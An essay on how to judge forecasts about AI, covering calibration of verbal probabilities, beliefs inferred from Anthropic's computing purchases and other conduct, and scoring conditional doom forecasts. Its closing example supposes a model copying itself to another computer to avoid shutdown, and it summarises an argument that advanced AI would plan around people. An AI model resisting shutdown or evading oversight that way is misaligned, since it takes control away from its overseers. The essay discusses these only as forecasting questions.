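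The mean absolute error, the average gap between the inferred probability and the outcome, was 0.356, compared with 0.50 for someone who said 50% every time. This linear score rewards exaggeration. Lehner and colleagues also grouped the events by inferred probability, rounded to the nearest ten points. The MITRE version of the paper gives the counts behind the results, which imply a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

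| Inferred probability | Events | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 20% | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 50% | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 60% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 41 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

If the documents had been perfectly calibrated, the first and last columns would match. The average difference, weighted by group size, was 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The largest differences were mostly in small groups. Lehner and colleagues also averaged the squares of these differences and got 0.018, compared with 0.025 for Tetlock's experts and 0.014 for a group of intelligence analysts who gave numerical probabilities for events in the Middle East and Africa. These groups forecast different events, so the comparison is loose, but authors who wrote in words seem to have been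 about as well calibrated as experts who gave numbers.

Since the raters sometimes contradicted each other, some of their verdicts must be wrong. The researchers estimated how many from the disagreement itself. Suppose each rater is right with probability *a*, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

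This comes to 79% if *a* is about 88%. Wrong verdicts pull the observed share of events that happened towards 50%. If 75% of events really happened and the verdicts are 90% accurate, raters will mark 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, as having happened. Reversing the calculation recovers the 75%. For events with an inferred probability of 90%, a version of this correction raised the share that happened from 80.4% to 84.2%, but the overall results barely changed.

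The correction probably overstates the raters' accuracy a little, because two raters who rely on the same news reports will share some mistakes, and those count as agreement. The 79% also leaves out every event that one of the raters found too hard to judge. The verdict on violence in Iraq came from a single rater because the other found the question too hard.

### Why the errors looked poor and the calibration looked good

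The average error of 0.356 seems high for authors whose calibration was off by only 11 points. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to which events authors choose to mention. Someone writing two pages on Iran will leave out what everybody expects, and will usually describe what is going to happen instead of what isn't. As a result, 114 of the 187 inferred probabilities were around 70, 80 or 90%. Even the events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%.

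Even a perfectly calibrated author would have a high average error on forecasts like these. Suppose such an author gives every event a 75% chance. Three in four events happen, each with a gap of 0.25, and the fourth does not, with a gap of 0.75, so the average error is 0.375. With the mix of probabilities in the table, a perfectly calibrated author should expect about 0.32, so most of the 0.356 came from writing about uncertain events and only a little from misjudging them.

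This makes error scores a poor way to compare people who choose their own subjects. A commentator who predicts that AI companies will release better models next year will get a better score than one who predicts when AI will automate most office work, but will have told the audience much less. Lehner and colleagues trust calibration more, because they can think of no reason why the choice of events would have made it look better than it was. That seems right for authors who leave out the easy forecasts. But an overconfident author could appear better calibrated by adding many safe predictions, all "almost certain", because the correct ones would offset the misses among the bolder ones.

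### Readers who already know what happened

Readers assigned probabilities to 11 of the 14 documents years after the events. If they knew that something had happened, they might have read the forecast as more confident than it was, which would make the author look more accurate. To check this, the researchers had the same readers assess three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year, and had the outcomes judged the following February.

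| | Events | Average error | Average deviation from perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratfor, read years later | 59 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Stratfor, read in advance | 52 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Hindsight should have made the older forecasts look better, but they look slightly worse. This is reassuring, though three documents are too few to prove much. The Sudan document supplied 14 of the 52 events that readers gave a low probability and that then did not happen. Their average inferred probability was 7.5%, so they improved the later group's results whether or not hindsight had helped the earlier group. A better test would give the same document to some readers who know the outcome and some who don't. Lehner and colleagues recommend a similar mix of informed and uninformed readers for future studies.

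Language models could now do the reading cheaply for thousands of statements. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what number each of 11 probability expressions meant. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

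When a word like "likely" appears in a claim, a model's estimate of whether the claim is true can affect how it interprets the word. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that…" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Whether the statement was true affected the models' answers much more than the people's. In one of their examples, a passage reported that scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that they "conclude" it. Given a matching passage about vaccines and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

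Belem and colleagues used trivia, not forecasts, and newer models may have less of this bias. But a model whose training data covers the events of 2025 could easily make the same mistake with a prediction for that year, reading correct forecasts as more confident than their wording and wrong ones as more hesitant. Anyone who uses models to interpret forecasts should choose ones whose training data ends before the events, or at least compare their readings with people's.

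### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Putting the same questions to different forecasters can avoid the problem of selective mention. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies. They posted the questions on the agencies' internal prediction market, where analysts used points to trade shares in outcomes and the price served as a probability. Meanwhile, the five readers inferred what the reports implied about each question.

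The market's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. The market had more recent news, because at least 13 days passed between a report and its questions. To allow for this, the readers estimated again what each report implied, this time in light of later events, but the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

The reports did much worse on calibration than the earlier documents had. Of 24 events with an inferred probability of around 70%, only eight happened. The readers also disagreed more, with inferred probabilities that differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. Some of this may be because the questions were rewritten. In Stastny and Lehner's invented example, a report warns of "widespread internal violence", and the market question asks whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a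 week. A reader then has to guess the probability of something the report didn't cover. But rewriting can't fully explain the market's lead, because the market did just as well on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vague language.

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) thought the comparison had not really tested the reports. The readers had stated their own forecasts before inferring any probabilities from the reports, and the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.52. The readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, but the inferred probabilities did worse, at 0.252. Mandel suspected that the readers had largely read their own beliefs into the reports and lost some accuracy in doing so.

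Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. If you guess the average temperature in Toronto for each month and then copy a forecast from a weather website, both sets of numbers will be higher in summer even though you copied without bias. A fairer baseline is the correlation between one reader's inferred probabilities and another reader's beliefs. That correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 for a reader's own beliefs. From the difference, they estimated that bias explains about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities. This figure is rough because there were only five readers, but it suggests that Mandel found a real problem and overstated it.

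They also disagree about what the score should measure. Mandel wants to know how well analysts forecast, and proposes trials in which some of them give numbers from the start. Lehner and Stastny want to know how accurate a report is as its readers understand it. If a report's writers had a number in mind but left it out, Lehner and Stastny see no reason to judge the report by that number.

Scoring the words as written is a mostly fair way to hold people to account. Authors choose their words, and they can prevent a misreading by printing a number. They can also ask a few colleagues what probability a draft seems to imply, as Lehner and Stastny suggest, and rewrite it if the answers differ widely. But the score then applies to the publication, and it may be better or worse than the author's judgement deserves. Sherman Kent's private 65% for an attack on Yugoslavia scored 0.42. If readers had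 taken "a serious possibility" to mean 30%, the estimate would have scored 0.09, and Kent would have looked like a good forecaster because his wording was unclear.

### What the method leaves out

Calibration can't settle a single case such as Altman's prediction about AI agents, and even assigning that prediction a probability would be hard. Petridis and colleagues review research in which people asked what probability "possible" conveys split into two groups, one answering near zero and the other near 50%. If readers split the same way over Altman's "may", their average will be around 25%, which neither group thinks he meant.

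The method also leaves out an author's reasoning. In the market study, readers moved their own forecasts away from what a report implied 37 times, and 32 of those moves made them more accurate. The readers had apparently learned something from the analysis that its authors had missed, and a score for the report's forecasts does not reflect that.

The method's largest omission is conditional forecasts. Lehner and colleagues extract only events that an author predicts without conditions, so they leave out sentences such as "if sanctions hold, the government will probably negotiate." One could extend the method to forecasts whose conditions came true, but raters would then have to judge two vague events instead of one. If they are 88% accurate on each, they will get both right only about 77% of the time. The extension also wouldn't cover the many important claims about AI whose conditions haven't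 been met yet, such as warnings of what will happen if a company builds superintelligence with today's methods.

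## The case for judging people by what they do

An executive can write that something "may" happen, but a contract for a data centre has to specify an amount and a date. People who never publish a forecast still have to decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to work before they know how things will turn out. If they are wrong, they can lose money or years of their career, whereas an essayist who exaggerates usually loses very little. So anyone who wants to know what a chief executive, a campaigner or a sceptic really expects could look at their decisions instead of grading their statements.

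Some decisions are strong evidence that a person's worry about AI is sincere. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares.

Economists have long studied this kind of inference. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) traces the problem of identifying people's beliefs to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in the 1920s that a degree of belief is roughly how far someone is prepared to act on the belief. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event by the bets they would accept on it.

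In one of Ramsey's examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is right but isn't sure, and sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The surer the traveller is, the less far they will walk to ask. Suppose the wrong road would waste an hour, and the traveller would make a detour of up to 15 minutes to ask, but no longer. Then the traveller must think there is a 25% chance of being wrong, because a 25% chance of wasting an hour wastes 15 minutes on average.

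### What one decision can show

Most decisions are less informative, because outsiders see that somebody acted but not what it would have taken to stop them. Suppose acting gains *G* if a forecast is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. For someone who gives the forecast a probability *p*, the expected gain is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only if

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

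Suppose a company spends $100 million on a product for AI agents. It expects to make a $300 million profit if agents catch on and to lose the $100 million if they don't. The spending is reasonable only if the company puts the chance of agents catching on above 100/(300 + 100), or 25%. This is an implied probability, the probability or range of probabilities that would make an action reasonable. Here the range is wide, since the company could believe 26% or 99%. If it had turned the project down, outsiders could infer only that it put the chance below 25%.

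The bound is also only as accurate as the estimates of *G* and *L*. If an outsider knows the cost but can estimate only that the profit would be between $50 million and $900 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 67%.

Competition lowers the threshold. Suppose that staying out would cost the company $600 million in lost business if agents became popular. Acting would then leave it $900 million better off than not acting, and the threshold would fall from 25% to 10%. Competing companies can therefore spend heavily on a future they consider unlikely.

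### The same choice from different beliefs

The economist Charles Manski points out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that the choices economists observe may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Two chief executives might, for example, turn down the same data centre, which would earn either of them an extra $100 billion if demand for AI soared. One would lose $50 billion if it didn't, so the refusal implies that this executive puts the probability of soaring demand below 33%. The other would lose the whole company, which this executive values at $300 billion, so the refusal implies only a probability below 75%. The second executive may think demand is more likely than not to soar, but an outsider cannot tell this from the choice.

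Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people hold particular expectations. Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities and use the answers to check those assumptions. His approach counts against the idea that watching what people do makes it unnecessary to ask them.

*Belief identification by proxy* describes another difficulty, using the example of a woman whose husband is ill. Someone tries to use the bets she would accept to work out how likely she thinks he is to recover. But money may be worth more to her in one outcome than in the other, and this will affect her bets whatever she believes.

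With AI the problem can be extreme. Money might matter much less once AI has made most things cheap, and it won't matter at all if AI has killed everyone. If someone expects money to be worth a tenth as much in the world where a forecast comes true, an even-money bet on that forecast makes sense only if they are more than about 91% sure of it. Someone who is 80% sure should refuse the bet, even though refusing will make them look like a hypocrite.

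Sometimes we need to know what people believe, and not only how they behave. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor wants the expert's actual beliefs in order to make a different decision, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. Legislators are in much the same position with AI companies. They would like to know when a company's leaders expect AI to outperform people, but have little use for a prediction of how many chips the company will order.

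### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to make this inference about Anthropic's chief executive while talking to him. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI systems that at least match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. He was at least 90% confident that this would happen within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years, and Anthropic had publicly predicted it for late 2026 or early 2027.

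Patel pointed out that such a system would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it so soon should want the biggest data centre they could get. But Amodei had been describing Anthropic as buying computing power more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought this caution would make sense for someone who expected slower progress. Later in the interview, he said Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with AI taking ten years to generate trillions of dollars of value.

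Amodei answered that he was much less sure about revenue than about the technology. After the geniuses arrived, trillions of dollars in revenue might take one year, two years or perhaps even five to follow, because customers take time to adopt anything and new drugs need trials and factories. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide early how much computing power it would need in 2027. Its revenue was around $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

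A hypothetical example shows how modest buying can fit Amodei's stated odds. Suppose a very large order would bring in an extra $300 billion if the revenue arrived in time, and would destroy a company worth $200 billion if it did not. The order is worth placing only if the chance of timely revenue is above 200/(300 + 200), or 40%. Revenue arrives in time only if the technology exists and customers start paying soon enough. If the technology has a 50% chance of existing, and customers then have a 40% chance of paying in time, the chance of timely revenue is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. That is too low to justify the order, even though the chance of the technology alone is above 40%.

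| Condition for the order to pay off | Probability | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives | 50% | +$50 billion |
| The technology arrives and revenue follows in time | 20% | −$100 billion |

With these payoffs, a company that declines the order reveals only that the product of its two probabilities is below 40%. An executive who gives the technology a 50% chance should decline if the chance of timely revenue would then be below 80%. Even one who gives the technology a 90% chance should decline if the chance of timely revenue would then be below 44%.

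At a conference in December 2025, Amodei explained how he decides how much computing power to buy. According to The Decoder, he wants to buy only as much as Anthropic could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one so poor that he would expect to do better nine times out of ten. By the formula, insisting on a 90% chance of being able to pay is reasonable if the loss would be nine times the gain. So the size of Anthropic's orders reflects how bad Amodei thinks a bad year could be, and an outsider who takes it for his best guess about the year will think him more pessimistic than he is. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* quotes him as saying at the same event that the room for error depends on Anthropic's profit margins. Two companies with identical beliefs but different margins should therefore buy different amounts.

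Patel's best reply was that geniuses don't have to wait for customers. If a bank or a drug company is slow to hire them, they can start their own company, or stay in the data centre and improve AI. This would greatly raise the chance of timely revenue, perhaps enough to justify the order. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would bring enough extra benefit to be worth the risk of ruin. Patel thought it would if a competitor was spending the trillion.

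Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't preparing to spend trillions by 2029, when even the slowest version of the one-to-three-year forecast would have come true. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry, which he said was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. His answer shows that somebody is buying on that scale, but not that Anthropic is, and he declined to give the company's own figures.

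In a later episode, *Dylan Patel*, Dwarkesh Patel explained that he had not been urging Amodei to buy more, and had only meant that Amodei's statements were inconsistent with each other. That claim is too strong, because the statements are consistent if revenue is uncertain enough. Still, the purchases are slightly better evidence for long timelines than for short ones. Suppose that executives with Amodei's stated beliefs would buy this cautiously 60% of the time, and executives who expected a ten-year wait would do so 90% of the time. Cautious buying would then be 1.5 times as probable under the second view (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should move to 60% for the long wait. These percentages are invented, but realistic ones probably wouldn't settle the matter either.

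Patel was also suspicious of Anthropic's plan to become profitable in 2028, because he thought a company that believed in the geniuses would reinvest everything. Amodei said that profit mostly depends on how well a company has predicted demand. He gave a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion on computing, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and the other half for research, and so makes $50 billion. If fewer customers come than expected, more of the computing is left for research and the profit disappears. On this account, a profit can mean that the company underestimated demand when it ordered its computing, which is somewhat awkward for Amodei because he denied underinvesting.

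### The orders that followed

By May 2026 Anthropic's caution in buying computing power had contributed to a shortage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year, which means they roughly tripled in three months. Amodei blamed this growth for the shortage, and Anthropic turned to a rival, Elon Musk, for help. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, had already said that Anthropic purposely bought less than it could have, and was having to use lower-quality suppliers and pay more than if it had signed earlier. OpenAI had made bolder deals and would have more computing power by the end of the year.

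A company that plans for the 10th percentile should expect to run short most of the time, so Anthropic's regret doesn't show that the original decision was unreasonable or that Amodei privately doubted his forecast.

Anthropic has since committed itself to far larger sums. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an amended filing that the company made in November, before its public share sale. Of the $900.9 billion, which is mostly for computing, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $16.28 billion for the first half, so third-quarter revenue must have been about $17 billion, or $68 billion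 at an annual rate. The payments due within a year were therefore slightly more than the company's annualized revenue, not counting staff costs.

Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. The company has offered discounts for multi-year commitments, but it still says it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its obligations. Its leaders took on those obligations because they are confident about demand. The obligations are better evidence of their beliefs than the cautious buying was, because a mistake would cost much more. But they could have signed the same contracts if they expected only steadily better coding tools and no country of geniuses.

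The larger orders are also not evidence of a change of mind about the technology, because a company that earns $68 billion a year can survive contracts that would have ruined it at $10 billion. The contracts average a little over $100 billion a year until 2030, which seems low for someone who told Patel it was hard to imagine the industry without trillions in revenue by then. But Anthropic can sign more later, so these contracts don't show the most it plans to spend. Each time, it is choosing between buying now and waiting.

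Different measures of spending can also support opposite conclusions. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing only threefold a year. Judged by growth, Anthropic looks more optimistic than OpenAI, despite its reputation for caution.

A company may also buy less than its leaders' forecasts would suggest because it can't borrow enough. Dylan Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, then agreed once it had raised more. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies. Two months later, Hoffman reported in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were increasingly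 fearful and exasperated. To infer a company's beliefs from its spending, an outsider therefore has to know what credit was available in the month it placed its order.

Larger companies face a smaller risk of ruin. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that, as of February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion. These companies have other profitable businesses, so their executives could spend this much while being less confident about AI than Amodei. Amodei also accused some unnamed competitors of not having "written down the spreadsheet" and of doing things because they sound cool. If he is right, we can't infer a probability from their spending, because the formula assumes that somebody has compared the gain with the loss.

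### Hiring, safety and grants

Hiring seems to offer a simple test of predictions about automation. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places, and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by that much eventually. So if an AI company keeps recruiting engineers, an outsider might suspect that it doesn't believe its own forecasts. Amodei even suggested to Patel that, past a certain point, a company might do better to hire stronger engineers than to buy more computing power for research.

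A company that hires engineers may still expect AI to take over their current tasks, since engineers can then supervise the AI. A company competing for scarce talent may also want engineers now even if it will need far fewer in three years. Companies can reverse a hiring decision much more easily than a five-year computing contract, so they risk little by hiring. Hiring is therefore weak evidence of what a company expects in the long run. A hiring freeze is just as ambiguous, because investors may have demanded lower costs.

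People who doubt that AI companies take catastrophe seriously often point to how little the companies spend on preventing it. Outsiders can't easily find out how much that is. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to safety, and some research makes models both safer and more useful.

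If the figure were available and turned out to be small, it could mean that the company's leaders think a disaster is unlikely, or that they think more money wouldn't prevent it. If a disaster would cost the company $500 billion, an extra $1 billion of research is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. Leaders who put the risk at 10% would still refuse to spend the money if they thought the research had less than a 2% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. They might also ignore most of the harm, because it would fall on other people.

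Competition is another explanation. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's view that Anthropic would be beaten and go out of business if it held back while its competitors kept releasing models, and describes investors as desperate for a return. Leaders under such pressure might cut safety work that they sincerely believe is needed. Their sincerity would not make the company any safer, and a regulator may reasonably care more about what the company spends on safety than about what its leaders believe.

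Grantmakers face less commercial pressure, but their spending depends on who applies. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. The $40 million, as a share of its budget, is therefore an imperfect measure of how worried it was about AI, because the amount partly reflected the supply of researchers.

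### Retirement savings

People's decisions about whether to save reveal something about what they expect. In August 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, but he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people were still alive. Without their explanations, nobody could have told from their finances whether they expected extinction or abundance.

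The threshold also depends heavily on how patient someone is. Suppose putting $10,000 into a pension brings a net benefit worth $15,000 if the world stays roughly normal, and wastes the whole $10,000 if it does not. Saving makes sense if the chance of a normal world is above 40%, so someone who refuses to save must think upheaval more than 60% likely. A less patient person might value the net benefit at only $2,000, and a 17% chance of upheaval would then be enough reason not to save.

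Many people save nothing because they can't afford to, and others save only because their employer enrols them automatically. A sceptic's continued pension contributions are therefore hardly any evidence against rapid AI progress. Soares's choice is more informative because it is unusual and costly. However, he told a journalist about it, and a large part of his job is persuading the public that AI is dangerous.

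### Lists of broken words

Critics also collect cases where companies' conduct seems to contradict what they say. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, pairs Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California. It pairs a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The list also includes Altman's statement that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us" and his later statement that artificial general intelligence would change the world much less than people think.

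The entry about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most damaging of these if ControlAI has described the commitment fairly, because a company can break a promise not to do something whatever it believed about the future. The lobbying is weaker evidence, because someone who expects a disaster can still think a particular law would not prevent it, or can put profits first. Altman's two remarks are statements, not actions, so they may show only that he changed his mind, or that he was describing the worst case in one and the likely case in the other.

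ControlAI went looking for contradictions, so its list can't show how often AI companies do what their statements would lead people to expect. To measure that, someone would have to choose the statements before looking at the conduct, then count both matches and mismatches. They should do the same for campaigners and sceptics.

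## The case for judging arguments instead of forecasts

When people's conduct matches their words, it shows only that they mean what they say. Nate Soares may be sincere in not saving for retirement and still be wrong about the end of the world. Finding out requires examining the claim itself, which is the title of his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for about two decades. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Soares and Yudkowsky write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes this line and objects that the book offers thought experiments instead of evidence.

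The review also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research will inevitably produce such machines. That can't be right, because it criticizes them for wanting to outlaw the research. Their forecast is conditional and has no date. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter introduction to the same case, describes AI that can do anything a human can do as seemingly "within reach", a phrase that doesn't specify a year.

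Yudkowsky and Soares think they don't need to give a date for their prediction. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that an ice cube will almost certainly melt, although nobody can calculate exactly how. They write that much of physics is like this, because "we know where almost all paths lead".

Casinos rely on the same reasoning. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets $1 at a time on red at an American roulette wheel until reaching $200 or going broke. Nobody can predict the next spin or how long the money will last, but the gambler has a more than 99.99% chance of going broke. We can be this confident because we know the odds on each spin, whereas people disagree about the odds with AI.

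Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that an AI that can solve many new and difficult problems has to weigh possible outcomes and plan towards some of them. He says developers can't reliably control which outcomes it plans towards, and most possible outcomes would be easier to reach without people in the way. He concludes that it hardly matters which company builds such an AI first, or when. Each step is open to dispute, and none is as well supported as the physics of melting ice. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in a 2021 debate with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, which they later published. He said they wouldn't be having the debate "if this was a matter of thermodynamics." Quirk suspects that the ice cube analogy suggests even more certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares have.

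### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want arguments instead of forecasts, but they are sceptical about catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that if somebody announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for the evidence. They argue that we should ask the same of forecasts of human extinction from AI, and that none of the usual ways to justify a probability works for those forecasts.

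Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about it. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity without a precedent, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. We have no comparable theory of technology and governments, so forecasts of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

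Someone who has called many elections correctly hasn't shown any skill at predicting aliens, so a good track record may not tell us whom to believe on an unrelated question. Track records are also little help in judging estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably who is better.

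That number is too pessimistic. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. Only the 800 or so with a true probability below 1% would matter, because the forecasters would agree on the rest. Still, it would take a long time to write 800 questions about very unlikely events and wait for them to resolve, and the winner might have no skill at forecasting AI.

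Narayanan and Kapoor object to some forecasts about AI, but they accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because milestones happen often enough to show who is good at predicting them. They notice, though, that questions with clear answers tend to tell us little. When forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate, because the question required only that AI do well on certain graduate exams.

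They mainly argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, based on a probability estimate that nobody can explain to the public. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute has a good reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Hearings and workshops on AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, and few participants say what probability they have in mind. Withholding the number leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder to criticise.

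Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that the uncertain risk could be high as well as low, and that policies should also make sense if it is high. The essay leaves aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it can't be used to estimate how large the risk is.

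One compromise is to state a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might also have stars, but which nobody has checked. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. A single number would not show how much of the uncertainty comes from the unchecked sides.

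### Scoring a forecast that begins with "if"

A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. Suppose someone says, "If this company releases its new model in March, there's an 80% chance that its main rival will cut prices by June." If the company releases the model in March and the rival cuts prices by June, the Brier score is 0.04. If the rival doesn't, the score is 0.64. If the company doesn't release the model in March, the forecast gets no score.

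This rule still rewards honesty. Let *c* be the chance that the condition comes true. Someone who believes *q* and states *p* should expect to add this much to their total score:

*c* × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

The total is lowest when *p* equals *q*, whatever *c* is, provided that the forecast doesn't affect *c*.

A conditional forecast should not be marked correct just because its condition fails, as a logician might mark it. Under that rule, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and "if anyone builds it, everyone gets rich" would both be correct in every year without superintelligence.

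Under the proper rule, Yudkowsky and Soares have no score yet, and their readers may not agree on when they should get one. If an AI outperformed most experts and nobody died, a critic could count this against their book, and a supporter could answer that the system wasn't yet superintelligent.

If somebody builds superintelligence and people survive, the forecast will have failed. An author who had given it 95% would get a Brier score of about 0.90. If everybody dies, the score would be 0.0025, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Bets on the end of the world have the same problem. People can therefore only see such forecasts fail or go unscored, however good the forecasts are. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to the book, has a title that slightly overstates the problem. Survival would falsify the forecast, but only after people had taken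 the risk of building superintelligence.

Governments might also heed the warning and ban superintelligence. The condition would then never be met, and many people would remember the book as a false alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to bring about such a ban, so their forecast is meant to affect *c*, and the usual guarantee of honesty no longer holds. If they care more about a ban than about their record, they have a reason to exaggerate.

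It would help to forecast what will happen with AI if nobody takes precautions, but nobody can say clearly what "no precautions" would mean. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Such a forecast is easy for asteroids, because they don't respond to what people do.

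### Comparing views before the end

A view about the end of the world may also imply something about next year. If it does, people can compare it with a rival view by asking how probable each one made the events they observed that year.

Suppose the worried view is that advanced AI will usually resist being shut down, and the relaxed view is that it rarely will. Before anyone knows the answer, supporters of each view state the chance that, by the end of 2028, independent testers will catch a model copying itself to another computer to avoid shutdown. The worried say 0.6 and the relaxed say 0.2. These numbers are invented. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, and an onlooker should multiply the odds on the worried view by 3:

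new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

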